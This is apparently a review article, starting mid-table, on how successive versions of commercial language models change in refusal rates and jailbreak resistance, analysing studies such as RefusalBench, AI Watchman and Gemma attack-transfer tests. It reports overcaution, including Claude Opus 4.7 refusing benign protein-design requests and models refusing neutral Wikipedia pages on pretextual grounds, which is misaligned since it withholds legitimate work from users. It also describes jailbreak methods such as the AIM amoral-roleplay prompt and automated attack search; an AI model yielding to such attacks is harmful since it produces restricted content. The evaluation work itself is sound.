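| Request | GPT-4.1 refusals that flipped | GPT-4o refusals that flipped |
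|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Code that records keystrokes | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave a full or partial answer to at least one rewording of 32% of the requests, and GPT-4o did so for 28%. A tester who tidies up the wording between two test dates could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a model update.

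The figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone. Some of Heverin's rewordings asked for a general description instead of working details, which is a less dangerous request. Heverin also does not report sending the original wording 25 times, so some of the flips may be due to random variation.

### Changed judges, partial rollouts and repeated testing

Most large studies use a language model to classify replies, and a change of judge can look like a change in the model under test. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku classify the same 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89.1% of them, but Llama counted 87.0% of the replies as refusals and Claude counted 80.4%. If a tester had used Llama in March and Claude in June, refusals would have appeared to fall by 6.6 percentage points even though the replies were identical.

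A single judge can also be inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same reply five times to each of 154 prompts, but for 9 of those prompts Claude 3.5 Haiku did not give all five copies the same label.

Outsiders can save a model's old replies and have one fixed judge classify them together with the new ones. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases then cancel out as long as they affect both sets equally. The exception is a change that the judge can't recognise. For example, a judge that can't identify dangerous combinations of medicines may miss that the new version has started recommending one.

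Providers often give a new version to only some users at first. Suppose the current version refuses 10% of a group of questions and the new version refuses 50%, but only a tenth of requests reach the new one. A tester would measure a 14% refusal rate and might report a small change for everyone instead of a large change for a few. If the provider keeps each user on one version, two testers could get 10% and 50% and each conclude that the other had made a mistake. The provider may also abandon the trial before anyone can repeat the test.

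Very small trials are hard to detect. When Dima and colleagues replaced 1% of one model's texts with another's, their test did not detect the change, even with 22,000 texts, though it did detect differences of about four percentage points. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading their requests over several days and accounts, if the provider's terms allow it.

Frequent testing creates false alarms too. At the 5% level, a company that tests an unchanged model every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. A company that checks 20 independent groups of questions after a single update has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* includes a standard remedy, Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20 (0.0025), the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on.

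### A function that passed one day and failed the next

A single observation can establish little about a silent update, as an apparent case in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) shows. The researchers gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models through the web interface and ran each prompt three to five times. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change was responsible.

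A fault on Anthropic's side may explain the result, since the company has confirmed faults of this kind in the past. But Chishti and colleagues also saw identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it equally well. If Sonnet 4 always had a 20% chance of writing an unsafe version, three runs a day would give three passes on the first day and at least one failure on the second about 25% of the time. The pattern could also have appeared in any of 25 prompts. Even if each prompt had only a 2% chance of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 40%.

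The stability of Sonnet 4.5 doesn't show that the other model changed, because Sonnet 4.5 may be less likely to make this mistake. If there was a change, it could have come from the weights, the system prompt or the servers. Fifty saved replies from each day would have been much stronger evidence of a change, but they would not have identified its cause.

The paper's main proposal is that companies write down what their application needs from a model, test each kind of risk separately, and hold back any update that fails. This works when a company can choose which model version it uses. If the provider changes the model behind a name already in use, the company can only respond afterwards, for example by switching to a different model.

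Checking a model against the limits also requires enough runs. In one example, Chishti and colleagues allow no security violations. A model that passes five runs out of five could still fail up to 45% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the company would need about 300 runs without a failure.

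## Measured changes in what models refuse

Researchers have rarely sent the same requests to successive versions of a commercial model and counted the refusals. Studies from 2023, 2025 and 2026 did this and found changes that the providers had not announced, though the evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. For one task, they wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, such as how to make money by breaking the law, and labelled the replies by hand. They then repeated the questions inside a jailbreak called AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian"), in which the user tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. The table gives the share of questions each version answered directly.

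| Model and type of request | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, question inside the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, question inside the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became stricter on both measures, and its fall from 21 answers to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for GPT-3.5 was only six questions, so it could be noise. In June GPT-3.5 refused 92% of the questions when asked plainly but answered 96% of them inside the jailbreak, so its refusal rate on plain questions gave almost no information about how easily a user could get round its refusals.

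GPT-4 also began declining more harmless questions. Its response rate on a set of US opinion survey questions fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June.

When OpenAI announced the June versions, it described function calling and better steerability but did not mention refusals. Chen and colleagues tested dated snapshots, so they measured a change between versions. But later that month OpenAI moved the general names `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` to the June versions, so customers using those names got the change without choosing it.

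In the best-known criticism of the study, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that Chen and colleagues had measured a change in behaviour, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. The first version of the study tested whether the models could recognise prime numbers, but every number in the test was prime. A model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would therefore appear to have lost the ability to recognise primes.

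Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so the critics were right that it was giving almost every number the same answer. The criticism matters less for the refusal results, because they measure behaviour, and a user who is refused gets no answer whether or not the model could have given one. A more serious limit is that the refusal tests used 100 questions and one jailbreak, which cover very little of what people ask.

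SORRY-Bench (2024) is a larger set of unsafe requests that includes 20 kinds of rewording. It found that phrasing, dialect and formatting alone can change refusal rates substantially.

### Repeating Wikipedia every two weeks

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues: 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 from research on censorship in China. For each issue, they collected about ten Wikipedia pages and fixed the text at one revision, for a total of 3,121 different pages.

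AI Watchman sends each page to a model, preceded by the words "repeat after me". It counts a refusal when the reply contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or an error code for blocked content. In summer 2025, Dai and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model. They also sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for harmful content.

The task is to recite an encyclopedia article, which few people ask a chatbot to do. A model that won't repeat the page on medical abortion may still answer a question about it. However, the text is neutral in tone and never changes, so a change in refusals cannot come from the request.

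OpenAI had announced in the GPT-5 system card that the model would refuse outright less often. AI Watchman also found a drop, with an average refusal rate of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. Almost all of the drop comes from fewer refusals that gave the length of the text as a reason, which made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these cases, both models refused a little over 1% of the pages.

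GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that it was too long and complex, but it repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases, so length may not have been the real reason. Dai and colleagues therefore don't accept the models' explanations at face value.

The refusal count also excludes some of the ways GPT-5 avoids complying. It may summarise the text neutrally, remove the graphic parts, or agree to repeat the text and then stop partway through. Dai and colleagues found these responses too laborious to classify automatically in every run. Some of the announced fall in refusals may therefore be a change in how GPT-5 refuses, and users may not be getting much more of the text.

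### Israel and abortion

The models kept the same names through the unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a similar rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza, or testing a new policy on one model.

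With about ten pages per topic, a rise from 20% to 60% means roughly two refused pages became six. Even if all four changes went towards refusal, changes equally likely to go either way would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Dai and colleagues picked out this topic from 421 after seeing the results, and among so many topics a few will jump by chance. The 18 August run was also incomplete, with results for 2,650 of the usual 3,774 items (a page counts once for each topic it belongs to).

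GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent in general, repeating 173 of the pages in some runs and refusing them in others. That is close to the number it refused in a single run (183 on 26 August and 194 on 1 September). DeepSeek's model was inconsistent on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese. A jump of four pages is therefore weak evidence of a new policy for GPT-4.1, though it would be striking for DeepSeek's model.

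The abortion results are more convincing because Dai and colleagues followed them up. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, which again means about two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-5's replies cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages" and dangerous procedural details as reasons for refusing. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate for the same category reached 30%.

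Dai and colleagues then sent four of the pages 100 times each. They describe this as a check on the GPT-4.1 rise, so it does not directly test the change in GPT-5.

| Wikipedia page | Result before the reruns | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | Not refused | 0 |

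In the other 12 reruns of "Abortion", the model avoided repeating the text without openly refusing. The third row shows that a single run can be misleading. GPT-4.1 had repeated "Anti-abortion movements" when AI Watchman asked once, but refused three-quarters of the time when asked repeatedly.

The reruns support a real change in GPT-4.1. If its refusal rate for the "Abortion" page had always been 88%, the model would have avoided an explicit refusal in both complete earlier runs only about 1.4% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the evidence for a change, since Dai and colleagues chose the page because its result had just changed. A hundred reruns from August would have settled whether the rate had changed, but each ordinary GPT-5 run cost $150 to $210, and repeating every prompt 100 times would cost about 100 times as much.

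Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased, but write that they "can only speculate" about the reason. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that lets private citizens sue distributors of abortion medication, and the subject was in the national news. The timing is consistent with a response to these events, but an unrelated update to a medical safety filter could also explain the increase. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on abortion.

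### Changes that the same data nearly caught

AI Watchman was also running when DeepSeek replaced the model behind `deepseek-chat` with V3.1 on 21 August 2025. The refusal rate in English rose from 2.5% on 14 August to 4.7% on 29 August, but the second run covered only 1,480 of the 3,774 items and may have included a disproportionate number of those that DeepSeek refuses. Comparing only the items in both runs would show whether the update had any effect.

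Two versions of OpenAI's moderation endpoint show a clearer difference. The older version, which Dai and colleagues date to July 2024, flagged 12 of the 3,774 items. The version in use in 2025 flagged 90, and the count was almost identical in every complete run that summer. Most of the flags were for violence, even on biographical pages. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A developer who blocked everything the endpoint flagged would have blocked more than seven times as many of these pages after switching to the newer version.

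### Protein design and Claude Opus 4.7

The strongest evidence that refusals increased between named versions concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with computational protein design. The requests form 47 groups of three, and those within a group differ only in the target protein.

In one group of requests, the user asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign request, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline request, and a bacterial toxin under special US controls in the dual-use request (one with both peaceful and harmful applications). Public databases and official lists of dangerous organisms determine each request's tier, so the researchers did not have to judge it.

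Weidener and colleagues sent every request to every model five times with the same short system prompt, which described the model as a computational biology research assistant. Three language models from other companies classified the replies. The last row of the table shows results for a separate set of 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse.

| Type of request | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
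|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearly harmful | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each model replied five times to each of 141 requests, and the majority of its replies counted as its result. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same result on every request. Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, 112 individual trials changed towards refusal and one changed the other way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

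Weidener and colleagues score how well a model separates risky from harmless requests by subtracting its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything gets 0. Opus 4.6 scored 0.667 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, after refusing 3.0% of the benign requests and 81.7% of the dual-use ones. Grok's lead depends on counting both kinds of error equally, and someone more worried about a dangerous answer than a refused benign request might still prefer Opus 4.6.

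The researchers call the change in Opus 4.7 "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". Their test supports the first claim well, but it cannot establish the second. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and clearly harmful request in the test, so Opus 4.7 had no room to improve on them. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test jailbreaks, and a stricter filter might stop disguised requests that Opus 4.6 would have answered.

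"Benign" here also describes the target protein, and the same design technique could work on a dangerous one. Refusals by Anthropic's models seem to depend on the task. With human proteins as targets, the company's four models in the study together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A provider might defend this pattern as caution about powerful methods, but a researcher designing a drug against a human protein would still have their automated work stop at the first refusal.

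### What Anthropic announced

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had a "similar safety profile to Opus 4.6", with low rates of deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. It reported that the new model was more honest and more resistant to prompt injection, the use of hidden text to take control of a model. It also disclosed a modest weakness, a tendency to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances.

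These statements are consistent with RefusalBench's figures, because Anthropic was describing cases in which a model does something it shouldn't, while the figures concern refusals of harmless requests. But a biologist who read about a similar safety profile would have had no reason to expect refusals of benign protein-design requests to more than double. The one weakness Anthropic disclosed, which concerned drugs, would if anything have suggested a slightly more permissive model.

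Anthropic gave more useful notice of its new cybersecurity safeguards. It announced that they would automatically block prohibited or high-risk requests, and invited security professionals with legitimate work to join a verification programme. Customers in that field therefore knew to expect more refusals and where to apply for access. The announcement contains no equivalent for biology.

Anthropic also advised customers on moving from Opus 4.6. It called Opus 4.7 a "direct upgrade" and said to plan for a new tokenizer and more thinking at higher effort settings, both of which affect how many tokens a customer pays for. Elsewhere it warned that Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally, so customers might need to rewrite their prompts. It gave no warning about refusals, although these could matter more to a protein-design company than the cost of tokens.

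The announcement does not mention biology, but it refers readers to the system card for the full safety evaluations, so Anthropic may still have documented the subject there. The omission does affect what most people learn. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, for example, repeats the announcement's safety statements almost word for word and includes no independent test.

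### How the researchers called Opus 4.7

Weidener and colleagues say they used a temperature of 0.7 for all 19 models, but Anthropic's API reportedly rejects custom temperature settings for Opus 4.7. If so, they must have used a different setting or reached the model some other way, and they do not explain which.

The discrepancy probably doesn't explain the result. If every call had failed and the software had counted the errors as refusals, the benign refusal rate would have been 100%, but Opus 4.7 answered almost a quarter of the benign trials. A higher temperature would have made its replies more variable, which should have produced changes in both directions.

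Using different services to reach Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would be a bigger problem, because a difference between the services' filters could account for some of the increase. The researchers used Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock and the gateway OpenRouter across the study, but did not say which served each Opus version. Running both versions again through the same service would remove the doubt.

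The researchers also define a refusal slightly differently in different parts of the paper, and a supplement gives the benign rate for Opus 4.7 as 78.3% instead of 76.6%. These inconsistencies are far too small to explain a rise of 43 percentage points.

### Filter or weights

Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to the "access path", their term for roughly the whole serving stack, and do not claim to have measured the weights alone. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of these models' 2,223 refusals (99.8%) have the same reason code, "safety policy". They consider this more typical of a few standard refusals than of a model reasoning about each case.

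That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When Bedrock's filter blocked a reply, the researchers assigned the "safety policy" code automatically, without using the three judges. In a follow-up test, most refusals by Anthropic's models were markers showing that a filter had removed the content, and the judges did not assess these either. If the same was true in the main test, the uniform code largely reflects that automatic labelling. The markers are better evidence of a filter, because a model that declines in its own words would not normally produce one.

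In the follow-up, Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests with five models. One prompt told the model to refuse whenever in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 86.7% of requests under this prompt and none under the other three. Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% under every prompt. The researchers see this stability as a sign of a filter that acts independently of the model, but Opus 4.7 already refused 97.2% of these requests under the original prompt, so its rate had little room to rise.

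Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under every system prompt, as a fixed filter would. On benign requests, however, its refusal rate rose from 41.7% to 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. A laboratory that explained its credentials to reduce refusals might therefore get more of them. This result comes from only 12 prompts and needs repeating, but it suggests that the system prompt affects either the filter or the model.

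The near-identical behaviour of the older models is probably the best sign that they share a filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the same majority result on all 141 requests, and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same refusal rates. Separately trained models would usually disagree on at least a few borderline cases.

A filter shared by all of Anthropic's models cannot by itself explain why Opus 4.7 differs, because the researchers tested all the versions in the same period. Anthropic may have set the filter more strictly for Opus 4.7, or trained the model to refuse more. Or the filter may check replies as well as requests, and Opus 4.7 may trigger it more often because its answers are more detailed. In that case, the model's better knowledge of biology would have caused more refusals without any decision to tighten the rules. RefusalBench's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

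If the refusals come from the model's weights, the 76.6% figure should stay roughly accurate for as long as the snapshot exists, but if they come from a filter, it applies only to May 2026.

### Refusals in the notes for Opus 5.5

Anthropic has since described refusals more openly in its developer notes. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists "More safeguard categories" among the differences from Claude Opus 5. According to this entry, the new model runs a safety classifier for biology in addition to the one for cybersecurity. A company that works with proteins would know from this to test its requests before switching models.

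The entry gives no refusal rates, so the company would still have to measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate work. According to the notes, the server marks a blocked response as a refusal and names the policy area responsible. A tester can therefore count biology blocks separately from replies in which the model itself declines. Weidener and colleagues could not do this reliably for Opus 4.7.

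Two other changes in the notes complicate a comparison with Opus 5. The default effort setting falls from high to medium, so a developer who uses the default would be comparing different amounts of thinking as well as different models. Customers also can't turn thinking off in Opus 5.5, so they can't follow Kaplan's recommendation to test a model both with and without reasoning. A fairer comparison of the two models' refusals would keep thinking on for Opus 5 and use the same effort level for both. Even then, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level.

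## Measured changes in resistance to jailbreaks

A newer version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Training for another purpose can weaken safeguards, and safeguards against known attacks may not stop new ones. A new feature, such as the ability to read images, gives attackers another way to attack the model. A more capable model can also be vulnerable to attacks that disguise a request so heavily that weaker models can't understand it.

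*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this last effect. It tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 questions on subjects that providers' usage policies restrict. Three of the methods that disguise the text succeeded on 6–11% of the questions with Llama 2 7B, a small model, and on 49–76% with the much more capable GPT-4. The two models differ in more than ability, but Chu and colleagues think GPT-4's skill at reading disguised text mainly explains the gap.

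### Attack success and refusals

An attack success rate means little without the model's refusal rates. A model that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. If attack success falls after an update, the model may have become better at recognising disguised requests, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind.

The share of prohibited questions that a model answers when asked plainly also matters. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 refused most sensitive questions in plain form but answered nearly all of them inside a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues' results for three successive small Llama models show that the opposite can also happen. The table gives the share of the 160 questions that each model answered.

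| How the question was asked | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Average of 17 jailbreak methods | 36% | 29% | 26% |
| Best of three popular handwritten prompts | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Most successful automated method | 88% | 88% | 55% |

With Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the average jailbreak worked less well than asking directly. The models probably recognised many of the prompts as attacks and refused questions they would otherwise have answered. The handwritten prompts that people share online had stopped working almost entirely by Llama 3, but the best automated method was as successful as before. A tester who used only well-known prompts would have concluded that Llama 3 was almost immune to jailbreaks.

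Averages also hide large differences between topics. Across all eight models, the jailbreaks raised the success rate for hateful content from 6% to 38%. For political activities, such as campaigning, the models answered 86% of the questions when asked plainly and 67% inside a jailbreak, so counting the answers given inside a jailbreak as successful attacks would exaggerate the jailbreaks' effect.

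Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies, and three people judged 640 of the same replies as a check. GPT-4's verdicts matched theirs in about 95% of cases, which is good enough for differences as large as these.

### GPT snapshots from 2023 and 2024

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), later extended to newer models, tested ten GPT snapshots with three automated jailbreak methods. GPT-4 again judged the replies. The table shows the share of prohibited questions each snapshot rejected, so higher figures mean more resistance. The last column averages the three methods.

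| Snapshot | Rejected when asked plainly | Rejected inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 53% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 67% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 32% |
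| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 38% |

GPT-4o became more resistant to jailbreaks with each snapshot, but the newest GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots were less resistant than the ones before them. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5 lost most of the resistance it had gained. It still rejected almost every harmful question asked without a jailbreak, so a test using only such questions would have shown practically no change.

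The size of a change also depends on the attack, so a single jailbreak score for each version would hide differences between attacks. From January to April 2024, GPT-4's rejection rate fell by 40 percentage points (from 54% to 14%) for one method and by five to seven points for the other two.

Customers who used the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` skipped the November snapshot, the most resistant of the three in the table. According to Liu and colleagues, the alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot until 16 February 2024, when OpenAI moved it directly to the January 2024 one. After the move, these customers' model began rejecting nearly all plainly prohibited questions, but its resistance to the three jailbreak methods hardly changed.

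OpenAI announced the alias change in its release notes. Liu and colleagues had also noticed it in their weekly tests, which showed a sharp shift between 12 and 19 February. Those tests measured how easily altered wording makes a model mislabel a text, because running every jailbreak each week would have taken too long. They later saw smaller shifts in GPT-3.5 and suspected further minor updates, but random variation could also explain those shifts. The weekly tests therefore cannot show whether OpenAI quietly patched any jailbreaks.

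During the same weekly tests, customers who let OpenAI choose the version by using the alias `gpt-4` got the June 2023 snapshot. That snapshot rejected only 54% of plain prohibited questions, and two of the three attack methods worked better on it than on any later GPT-4 snapshot.

### A safeguard announced in November 2023

Liu and colleagues searched OpenAI's announcements for an explanation of GPT-3.5's improvement. They found a November 2023 statement that the company had set up new systems to help keep "GPTs" within its usage policies, in addition to its existing measures against fraud, hate and adult content. They suggest that these systems made the November snapshot more resistant.

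Rejections inside a jailbreak rose from 23% to 44% in the outside test, which fits OpenAI's claim, but the claim and the test probably concern different things. The announcement Liu and colleagues cite introduced GPTs, the custom chatbots that people build within ChatGPT. Systems for checking those chatbots need not have affected a snapshot that developers call through the API. OpenAI may have trained the November snapshot differently, or put a separate filter in front of it, without mentioning either change in that announcement.

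The November snapshot was also worse at following instructions. When asked to label sentences as positive or negative, it gave the right label 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the June snapshot, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that the new safeguards caused this decline, but they could not test this from outside. Two unrelated changes in training could also have produced the better resistance and the worse instruction-following.

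### The same prompts for two generations of models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared four models with their successors, using people instead of a language model to judge the replies. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 prompts designed to obtain harmful content about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half were versions of the same requests that used an image. Each model answered each prompt once.

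Several people rated each reply from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it. If they gave a 1, they also noted whether the reply was a default refusal, in which the model declined entirely. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings, and the shares below come from the paper's counts of them.

| Model | Default refusal | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful |
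|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues report that attack success rose from 19% to 27% for the GPT models and from 9% to 19% for the Claude models. It fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral, made by the French company Mistral, and from 39% to 34% for Qwen, made by Alibaba. These rates closely match the third column of the table, except that the counts give 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Ford and colleagues therefore seem to have counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a successful attack. (In one passage they give much lower first-phase rates for GPT-4o and Claude, but the counts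 don't support those.)

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 depends on this definition. The scale describes mild harm as "minor, negligible impact", and the entire increase in attack success from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from ratings at that level. If only moderate or worse harm counts as a success, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o, and the share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Under both definitions, attack success rose for Claude and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. The evidence that a newer version became less safe is therefore stronger for Claude than for GPT, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rates of any model in the second phase.

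Fewer refusals also complicate the comparison. GPT-4o gave a default refusal in nearly two-thirds of the ratings, and 52% of the rest were at least mildly harmful. GPT-5 almost never gave a default refusal, and 27% of its other ratings were at least mildly harmful. GPT-5 still produced more mild harm in total because it engaged with many more of the prompts.

Almost three-quarters of GPT-5's ratings were for replies that engaged with the prompt harmlessly, for example by explaining a risk or helping with a safe part of the request, so the drop in default refusals does not mean that it did what the testers asked. For Claude, the harmful share of ratings without a default refusal moved in the opposite direction, rising from 12% to 19%. Fewer refusals alone therefore cannot explain Claude's overall increase in harmful ratings.

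In the study's results, Claude mostly avoided harm by giving harmless answers rather than refusing. Ford and colleagues attribute its good results to frequent refusals and write that it had the highest refusal rates in both phases, but by their own counts, GPT-4o refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Qwen Omni far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Differences between the raters may account for part of the apparent change. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve others rated the second, and nobody in the second group appears to have re-rated the old replies. Raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, the boundary on which the attack success rate depends. They gave the same rating 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-5. However, a second group that was stricter about everything would have raised the rates for all four model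 families, and two of them fell.

The success rate of text-only attacks on GPT fell from 30% to 26%, while the rate for attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%. The same update would therefore have made a text-only assistant slightly more resistant and an image-reading assistant less resistant. For Claude, both rates rose, from 12% to 20% for text and from 5% to 19% for images.

The fall in default refusals from 62.8% to 0.4% strongly supports OpenAI's statement in the GPT-5 system card that the model would refuse outright less often. The card's safety scores could also be accurate even though Ford and colleagues' attack success rate rose, because the two measure different things. OpenAI counted violations of specific policies, while Ford and colleagues' raters judged general harmfulness, so a reply the raters found mildly harmful could still comply with OpenAI's policies. The prompts also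 differed, and Ford and colleagues name the model only as "GPT-5", which covers more than one of the models in the card.

### Old attacks and new ones

Sending the same prompts to each version makes the comparison fair, but real attackers can develop new prompts when old ones stop working. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested both new and reused attacks on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Starting from 400 harmful requests, Mitra used an automated search to develop attacks against each generation separately, then tried each set of attacks on the other three generations.

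| Model | Success of attacks developed for it | Success of attacks developed for other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 59.4% | about 49–52% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 45.5% | not given here |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 68.7% | 44–46% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 33.9% | 14–18% |

The jailbreak success rate fell from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2, rose by 23 percentage points with Gemma 3, and fell by half with Gemma 4. Mitra ran the open weights directly, so no hidden filter can explain the differences. But the models also differ in size, and the study cannot separate the effects of size and training.

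Old attacks understated the vulnerability of the newer models. Attacks developed for other generations succeeded on Gemma 4 at most 18% of the time, while attacks developed for Gemma 4 itself succeeded about twice as often. A company that reruns old jailbreaks on a new model is therefore measuring only its resistance to old attacks. These attacks still showed that Gemma 3 was much less resistant than Gemma 4, so they can be useful for comparing versions even when they understate the risk.

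One of the study's results suggests that fixed tests would have detected the rise and fall, although Mitra argues that they would miss it altogether. The 400 original requests produced the same pattern when sent without any attack, and the search added only 7–14 percentage points. Gemma 3 must therefore have complied with more than half of the requests when asked plainly. Much of its decline was a change in ordinary refusals, which a simple set of tests would have caught.

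Mitra suspects that adding the ability to read images disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but a different mix of training data could explain the decline equally well. Gemma 4 can also read images and did much better, so any such damage is avoidable. The decline also varied by category. The success rate for misinformation rose from 29% with Gemma 2 to 99% with Gemma 3 and was still 77% with Gemma 4, while the rate for harassment was 22%, 29% and 2% for the same three models.

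The exact figures are uncertain. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and for cybercrime on Gemma 4 the three runs gave success rates of 3%, 50% and 92%. The rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the larger fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was not, which suggests that three runs are too few for a reliable test. A small language model judged the replies, and a larger one checked 52 of them. The two agreed 96% of the time on whether Gemma had refused, but only weakly on whether the content was harmful.

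### The case for patching quietly

Providers have a security reason not to announce that they have fixed a jailbreak. People using the jailbreak would know to try something else, and others would learn that it works on the old version, which may remain available for months as a snapshot, or indefinitely if people have downloaded the weights.

This is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack and the details of the safeguard that stops it, at least until the provider has retired the vulnerable version. It is a much weaker reason to hide that anything changed. Someone with a working jailbreak needs only one message to find out that the model now refuses it. The handwritten prompts that Chu and colleagues tested came from a public website where users voted for their favourites, so attackers could easily share what worked. Customers rarely run jailbreaks against their own products and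 are more likely to depend on the provider to tell them about a change.

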